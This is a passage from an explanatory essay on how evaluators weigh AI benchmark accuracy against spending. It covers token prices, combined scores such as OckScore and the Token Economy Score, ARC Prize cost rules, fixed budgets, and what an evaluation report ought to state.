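### Prices and their dates

Cost in dollars is the only measure that allows comparison across all kinds of tokens and all models, and buyers need to know it anyway. But prices also include the provider's margin and reflect competition, so they are a poor measure of compute.

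Output tokens, which most studies report, can be a small part of the cost. In *Tokens*, Ward (2026) analysed 1.55 billion tokens from work with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. At Claude Opus 5 prices, output made up 16% of the cost, and storing text in the cache and rereading it made up the other 84%. At Opus 5.5 prices, output made up 22% of the cost of the same tokens.

Prices can also change within weeks. *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than its predecessor and that Anthropic expects typical users to save 40%, presumably because the model also uses fewer tokens. Google had scheduled Gemini 4 Argon's introductory prices to rise on December 1. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) notes that discounts for caching, batches and large commitments can lower the actual price below the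 list price, and that the public record doesn't show what companies have negotiated.

The cost of reaching a given score has fallen especially fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study that tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about $0.30 per question in January 2025 to $0.0004 within 18 months. The cost falls by 66% a quarter when models first reach a score, and by 32% a quarter after two years.

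The cost of reaching a given score falls 13-fold a year, or 3.6-fold in six months. A model tested in September that costs a third as much as one that reached the same score in March has only roughly kept pace with that trend. A fair comparison would be with the cheapest model available in September that reaches the same score.

Other estimates of the decline vary widely with the method. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found rates between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year, but notes that much of the progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. The lowest cost of reaching an old score can therefore fall while the cost of reaching the best current score rises.

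Zhu finds a much slower decline by looking at the whole market instead of the cheapest model at each score. From January 2025 to July 2026, the list prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. Adjusted for the rising capability of the models on sale, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a wide margin of error (roughly 10% to 59%), and it didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu finds no clear decline in the price per completed task. That result doesn't contradict Epoch AI's, because Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, and Zhu applies token counts from mid-2026 to all earlier months.

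### Choosing a unit

Output tokens are usually enough to compare the compute one model uses at different effort settings, because the tokenizer and the number of parameters stay the same. If the runs differ greatly in length, the comparison also needs a correction for attention, and if the model uses tools, the count should include the tokens it reads. For comparisons between models, the right unit depends on the question.

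| Question | Unit |
|---|---|
| Will the run fit within the context window or output cap? | The model's own tokens |
| Which model writes more text to solve a problem? | Standard tokens, or characters |
| Which model needs less computation? | Operations, from active parameters, the model's own tokens and the length of the context |
| Which model is cheaper to use? | Dollars per task, at prices from a stated date |
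| Which model answers sooner? | Seconds, measured under similar load |

These units are not interchangeable. Even for a single model, time and tokens can move in opposite directions. The OpenCode harness, for example, cut Qwen's output by a quarter but took 50% longer. Outsiders usually can't compare the compute of closed models from different companies exactly, because they don't know the number of active parameters and often can't verify the token count. If a test gives two such models the same number of tokens or the same amount of money, the compute behind their answers may still differ several-fold.

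## How evaluators report accuracy together with spending

After choosing a unit for spending, evaluators must decide how to report spending with accuracy. Some combine the two into one score, some report them separately, and some fix the spending in advance and report only accuracy. The same test results can rank a different model first under each method.

### Accuracy divided by spending

The simplest combined score is accuracy per thousand output tokens. A model that solves 80% of a test with an average of 4,000 tokens per answer gets 20 points. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) cites accuracy per generated token as the typical efficiency metric. This score is a reasonable tie-breaker between models of similar accuracy, but otherwise it strongly favours short answers. A model that solves only 40% of the test but averages 1,000 tokens gets 40 points. On a multiple-choice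 test with four options, a model that guesses at random in five tokens gets 5,000 points, which no reasoning model could match.

Cost per correct answer is total spending divided by the number of correct answers. It is Zhou and colleagues' tokens per correct answer, measured in dollars instead of tokens. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) interprets it as the amount a user should expect to pay for one correct answer. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a user who keeps trying until one attempt succeeds will, on average, make 1/p attempts and pay c/p. At 2 cents per attempt and a 40% success rate, the average is 5 cents.

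Erol and colleagues calculate this separately for each problem, and the result is infinite for any problem the model never solves. They therefore include hiring a human expert, at the usual cost, as an option and take the cheapest option for each problem.

Dividing total cost by total correct answers across a benchmark is simpler, but it hides the problems a model can't solve. Suppose a model costs 1 cent per attempt, always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Its cost per correct answer is 2 cents, even though spending more would never solve the other half.

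### OckScore

For their benchmark, Du and colleagues subtract a penalty for length instead of dividing by it:

OckScore = A − 10 × ln(T/10,000 + 1)

Here A is accuracy in percent, T is the average number of output tokens, and ln is the natural logarithm. The penalty is about 1 point at 1,000 tokens, 7 points at 10,000 and 24 points at 100,000. Doubling the output from 20,000 to 40,000 tokens lowers the score by 5.1 points, but doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers it by less than one. The penalty therefore differs little between concise models and mainly affects models that write tens of thousands of tokens.

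Du and colleagues want a long correct answer to count for more than a short wrong one. The OckScore formula doesn't guarantee this because it works with averages. Qwen3.5-9B solved 21.5% of the problems but wrote so much that its OckScore was −3.9. A model that returned nothing would score zero and rank above it.

The weight of 10 is a compromise between two estimates. Du and colleagues first measured how much accuracy the models on the Pareto frontier gained from extra tokens, which gave a weight of about 20, with a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 29. They also listed 22 orderings they expected, such as a newer model ranking above its predecessor, and weights between 2 and 6 fitted these best. With a weight of 10, 19 of the 22 orderings hold. They call the weight a calibration and don't claim that it reflects what accuracy is worth to a buyer. Because they chose it partly to rank the expected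 models higher, the ranking is weaker evidence that those models are better.

### Four winners from one table

The main table in *OckBench* has 15 combinations of model and setting. Here are eight of them under four rules.

| Model and setting | Accuracy | Points per 1,000 tokens | Cost per correct answer | OckScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 90.0% | 6.8 | 44.2 cents | 81.6 |
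| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 86.0% | 18.3 | 16.4 cents | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 3.0 | 84.6 cents | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, maximum effort | 82.5% | 1.0 | 2.8 cents | 60.1 |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 82.0% | 25.8 | 5.8 cents | 79.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 23.3 | 5.1 cents | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.5% | 27.6 | 1.1 cents | 43.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 41.5% | 11.0 | 0.4 cents | 38.3 |

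A different setting ranks first in each column. GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort is the most accurate, and the same model at medium effort has the best OckScore. Gemini 3 Flash ranks first on accuracy per token and Gemma 4 31B on cost per correct answer, although these two have the lowest accuracy of the 15 settings. In the full table of 37 settings, GPT-5.5 with no reasoning effort would rank first on accuracy per token, with 100 points per thousand tokens, but it solves only 26% of the problems.

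The setting with the highest OckScore depends on the weight given to the penalty. Extra-high effort is 4 points more accurate than medium, but the logarithm in the formula is also 0.46 higher (0.845 against 0.385). The two settings therefore tie when the weight is 4/0.46, or about 8.7. Extra-high effort scores highest below that weight, and medium effort scores highest from there up to about 37, where GPT-5.4 overtakes it. Du and colleagues give two estimates of the weight, one on each side of 8.7, so the best setting depends on which estimate is used.

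The constant of 10,000 also affects the ranking, because the formula adds 1 before taking the logarithm. Du and colleagues say the constant only fixes the scale of the score, which is only roughly true. With a constant of 20,000 and the same weight of 10, extra-high effort would lead by a point. The lead at 10,000 could also be due to chance, since two more correct answers out of 200 would have put extra-high effort ahead.

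None of these rules takes into account what a wrong answer costs the user. Suppose the user notices every failure and pays a fixed amount to have each failed problem solved some other way. The best setting is then the one with the lowest total of model cost and repair cost. Applied to the 15 settings, this gives:

| Cost of repairing one failure | Cheapest setting overall |
|---|---|
| Under 5 cents | Gemma 4 31B |
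| 5 cents to $3.36 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, maximum effort |
| $3.36 to $6.43 | GPT-5.5, medium effort |
| Over $6.43 | GPT-5.5, extra-high effort |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash doesn't rank first under any of the four rules, yet it is the best choice over a wide range of repair costs. The last two boundaries are uncertain because they depend on differences of seven or eight problems, and the costs cover only output tokens. Still, a buyer can estimate the cost of a failure more easily than a suitable OckScore weight.

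### The Token Economy Score

Wani and colleagues propose a score for deciding whether to switch reasoning on. It divides the accuracy that reasoning adds by the factor by which it multiplies the generated tokens:

TES = (A_r − A_b) / (T_r / T_b)

A is accuracy in percent, and T is the average number of generated tokens; r marks the reasoning model, and b marks a baseline without reasoning. If the baseline scores 50% with 1,000 tokens and the reasoning model scores 80% with 10,000, the score is the 30-point gain divided by the tenfold increase in tokens, or 30/10 = 3. The researchers treat 1 as the break-even point but say this is only a convention.

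The baseline is usually the same model, or one from the same family, with reasoning off. Gemini had no such version, so Wani and colleagues compared it with the best non-reasoning model from any developer. The result of that comparison also reflects every other difference between the two models.

The study covers 151 runs, each pairing one of 27 model configurations with one of seven benchmarks. Most of the data came from Artificial Analysis. The average score was above 1 on AIME 2025, on LiveCodeBench (a programming test) and on IFBench (a test of following instructions). It was low on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps on tasks whose steps build on one another but does little for recalling facts, even when the questions are hard. This is plausible, but each average is based on only 9 to 13 pairs, and some baseline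 scores were already so high that they had little room to improve.

The score fell in all seven effort increases that the paper lists. For GPT-5.2 on AIME, it dropped from 8.0 at medium effort to 3.8 at extra-high, while accuracy rose by 2.3 points. A higher setting can still be worthwhile when the score falls. Measured on its own, that last step scored 1.02, just above the researchers' break-even point. Accuracy also fell in two of the seven cases, but only by 0.5 and 1.7 points, which is weak evidence that the extra reasoning did harm.

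One weakness of the Token Economy Score is that it rises when the baseline uses more tokens. In the example above, a baseline that needed 2,000 tokens for the same 50% would double the score to 6, although the reasoning model is no better. In one pair that Wani and colleagues excluded, a version of Grok generated 48,000 tokens with reasoning and 870,000 without it, probably because it got stuck in a loop. The formula would have multiplied any gain in accuracy by 18.

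The second weakness appears when reasoning lowers accuracy. A model that loses 5 points while doubling its tokens scores −2.5, but one that loses the same 5 points while using ten times as many tokens scores −0.5, so the more wasteful model gets the better score. Negative scores therefore show that reasoning did harm but can't be used to rank how bad it was.

### Score and cost side by side

An evaluator who publishes accuracy and spending separately doesn't have to decide how to weigh one against the other. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) began to report cost, time and output tokens per task alongside its Intelligence Index. At first it divided each total by the number of tasks, which gives tests with thousands of short questions a large influence. It now reports cost per task as a weighted average.

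The company takes token counts from the providers and combines them with regular measurements of how often each provider's cache works. The published cost is therefore an estimate of what a typical customer would pay, and can differ from the bill for the test. Time per task is output tokens divided by output speed, which leaves out the time tools take to run.

According to its methodology, Artificial Analysis gives each reasoning model the largest output its developer allows and every other model up to 16,384 tokens. The agent tests also limit turns, from 50 in a test of office software to 1,000 in a test of scientific work. Some have time limits too, so a slow connection to the provider could lower a model's score. These rules suit a comparison of the best each product can do, but the index alone doesn't show how much of a lead came from using more compute.

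The size of this effect is clear from the version of the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October.

| Model and effort | Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6.1 Sol by 3 points at maximum effort, but Sol beats Opus 5.5 by 20 points when each model spends roughly a dollar per task. Sol costs about 30% more in the second comparison, but that can hardly explain a 20-point gap. Both comparisons are correct, but the second requires results at several effort levels.

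In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's 57 points at about 15% of the cost per task. Lower prices could account for most or all of this saving. Sol's prices are a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's for new input and for output, and apparently a tenth for cached input, so Sol would cost between 10% and 20% as much if both models used the same tokens. The result therefore isn't evidence that Sol solves the tasks with less text or computation. On Artificial Analysis' separate index of coding agents, Sol scored 3 points lower than its own predecessor.

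Cost and token count can move in opposite directions. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the newer model wrote about 10 to 30% more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol but cost 31% less per task at maximum effort. Both models have the same prices for new input and output, so the saving must come from the larger discount on cached text, from less reading, or from both. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) found that Sonnet 5 would cost more per task than the higher-ranked Opus 4.8 once Sonnet 5's promotional prices ended. Sonnet 5 took about three times as many turns as Sonnet 4.6.

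Cost per task also depends on the tasks. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task in the September version of the index and $6.24 in the October version, which has harder agent tests. Comparing one model's September figure with another's October figure could misstate their relative cost by a factor of about two.

Other leaderboards also report cost alongside accuracy. Wani and colleagues note that MathArena, which tests models on mathematics competitions, tracks the cost of each problem. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), from a team led by Princeton researchers, runs agents in a standard harness and plots accuracy against cost. Its first study covered 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. In most comparisons, higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy. The team published its run logs so that others can look for the cause of the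 drop or recalculate costs when prices change.

### ARC Prize and the o3 result

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, made cost part of its rules after a result that was hard to interpret without knowing the cost. Its ARC-AGI tests began as coloured-grid puzzles like those Beger and colleagues used. In December 2024, the foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 400 public puzzles. The model scored 82.8% in one configuration and 91.5% in another that used about 172 times as much compute. Willison, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the first run cost $6,677, about $17 per puzzle, and that the cost of the second was undisclosed. At the same price per unit of compute, the second run would have cost about $1.1 million. The additional compute halved the share of unsolved puzzles, from 17.2% to 8.5%.

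ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* announced that every reported result would now have to include a measure of efficiency, starting with cost. The cost estimates for this model were unstable because OpenAI never sold the preview, so ARC Prize had to assume a price. On a second, unpublished set of puzzles, it first estimated that the cheaper configuration cost about $20 per task, but by June 2025 its results table listed the same result at $200. In a later note, ARC Prize recalculated the costs at $80 per million tokens, the price of o3-pro. It could have avoided these revisions by using token counts as the main record and calculating dollar costs from them.

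ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* reports that the version of o3 OpenAI released was much cheaper and less accurate than the preview on the unpublished puzzles.

| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, cheaper configuration | 75.7% | $200 |
| o3, high effort | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| o3-pro, high effort | 59.3% | $4.16 |

By these figures, the preview scored 15 points higher but cost 400 times as much per task. OpenAI had also trained the preview on three quarters of the public training puzzles, so spending may not explain the whole difference. o3-pro cost eight times as much as o3 without scoring higher, so spending more doesn't always raise accuracy. The foundation called accuracy scores reported alone "marketing, not science" and argued that developers should always report accuracy and cost together, because they can raise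 accuracy by using more compute.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and it counts missing outputs as wrong. The cost limit keeps the chart relevant to ordinary users, but it can hide the best score anyone has reached. It also loosens over time, because $10,000 buys more computation as prices fall. The foundation's contests set a much lower limit, which ARC Prize gave in June 2026 as $50 for 120 tasks, or about $0.42 per task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the second generation of puzzles at $0.20 per task.

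The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive environments. The Decoder reports that its score compares how efficiently an agent and a person complete each level, with no bonus for beating the person. To save money, the foundation planned to stop agents at five times the human number of attempts. The official leaderboard excludes custom harnesses, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97.1% in a familiar environment with a hand-built one. Because the score measures efficiency in actions rather than tokens, a model that writes a million tokens before each move can get the same score as one that writes a hundred, so the cost axis is still necessary.

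### Fixed budgets and curves

Evaluators who fix the budget in advance can report accuracy alone, since every model may spend the same amount. Epoch AI does this with its token limit on FrontierMath. A fixed budget favours models that use it well, and the results don't show how models would perform with more.

METR's *RE-Bench* (2024) shows why testing at a single time limit may not be enough. AI agents and human experts worked on the same machine-learning research problems. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours in total over several attempts, the people scored twice as high. These agents are now long out of date, but each limit alone would have supported a different conclusion about them. Publishing the curve of score against budget, as the UK's AISI recommends,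 avoids this problem.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has compared models in different ways depending on the question. When it compared two Chinese models on The Last Ones, it gave both the same token limit, which suits a question about ability. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, it compared what a user would pay for similar performance and found that one US model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model across 13 benchmarks, even though DeepSeek was known for low prices per token.

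### Converting reasoning into training compute

Epoch AI has also expressed the gain from reasoning as the extra training compute that would have produced it. It estimates that o1's gain over GPT-4o was equivalent to a ninefold increase in training compute. To make such an estimate, an evaluator measures how scores rise with training compute among models that don't reason at length, then extends that trend to the reasoning model's score.

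If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points and reasoning adds 19, reasoning is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(19/20), or about 9. The result is very sensitive to the trend. If a tenfold increase adds only 15 points, the same gain is equivalent to a factor of about 18. The method fails if no amount of ordinary training would reach the score.

A developer uses compute to train a model once, but the model uses more compute for every answer. By the usual approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens, a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text takes 6 × 10^24 operations to train. A model trained with nine times as much compute would typically have about three times as many parameters and three times as much text. Suppose the small model can match the large one by writing 15 times as many tokens, 7,500 instead of 500.

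| | Training | One answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with long reasoning | 6 × 10^24 operations | 1,500 trillion operations |
| Large model with short answers | 54 × 10^24 operations | 300 trillion operations |

The large model takes 48 × 10^24 more operations to train but uses 1,200 trillion fewer per answer, so the two models' totals are equal after about 40 billion answers. With fewer answers, the small model with long reasoning uses less compute in total, not counting the extra training that taught it to reason. Expressing a method's benefit as equivalent training compute is useful for tracking how quickly methods improve, but it isn't enough to determine which model takes less compute to use.

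### What the comparison is for

These rules differ mainly because evaluators want to know different things. The best argument for reporting the highest score a model can reach is that it shows what is possible. Someone who wants to know whether AI can carry out a certain cyberattack or prove a certain theorem learns little from a run that stopped early. The cost of reaching a given score has also fallen so quickly that an expensive result often shows what models will soon do cheaply. But it is hard to decide when to stop. If the score is still rising with spending, the highest score depends on how much the evaluator was willing to spend, and developers with more money have an advantage unrelated to their models.

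Equal spending is the better basis for claims about causes. A researcher who says that a new method or model reasons better has to rule out that it simply used more compute. When Wang and colleagues did so, much of the apparent benefit of debate and self-criticism disappeared. Testing at several budgets largely answers the objection that any shared budget suits some models better than others. Equal tokens also may not mean equal compute. That problem has no full solution for closed models, so evaluators usually have to compare them at equal dollars or equal tokens.

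For most buyers, the most useful figure is dollars per task at a stated accuracy, together with an estimate of what failures cost. They can't use a score that takes a thousand dollars per question, and they have no reason to care whether a cheap answer came from an efficient model or a discount. But dollars per task is a poor basis for claims about technology. Wani and colleagues calculated that Qwen3.6-27B cost $3.60 per million tokens from a cloud provider, while Qwen3-32B cost $0.52. On the researchers' own hardware, running at full load, the two cost 18 and 20 cents respectively, so the sevenfold difference came from the providers' prices rather than the models.

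A combined score such as OckScore fits none of these aims very well, because it doesn't report the highest score, equalise spending or use anyone's actual costs. It can still be useful for sorting a long list if the accuracy and token counts appear next to it, as Du and colleagues advise.

### What a report has to state

An evaluator doesn't have to decide which of these aims the reader has. With a full record of each attempt, others can apply whichever rule they need. Such a report would include:

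- The exact model version, the effort setting, the date and the provider.
- The prompt, tools and harness, and whether the model received feedback or could submit more than one answer.
- Every limit on output per call, total tokens, turns, time and money, and whether the model knew about it.
- How many runs reached each limit, and how the grader treated them.
- For every attempt, including failures, whether it was correct, the tokens written, the new and cached tokens read, the number of tool calls and the time taken.
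- Who counted the tokens and with which tokenizer, and whether the count includes hidden reasoning and parallel attempts.
- The prices used for each kind of token, with their date and any discounts.
- How many attempts each question got, how the evaluator chose or averaged the answers, and which runs were left out.
- The weight of each test in any average, for the spending as well as the accuracy.

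Few evaluators publish all of this. Du and colleagues come fairly close by publishing records of individual runs, which readers can use to recalculate the first four rankings above or try other weights. However, no record can show what would have happened above the limit.
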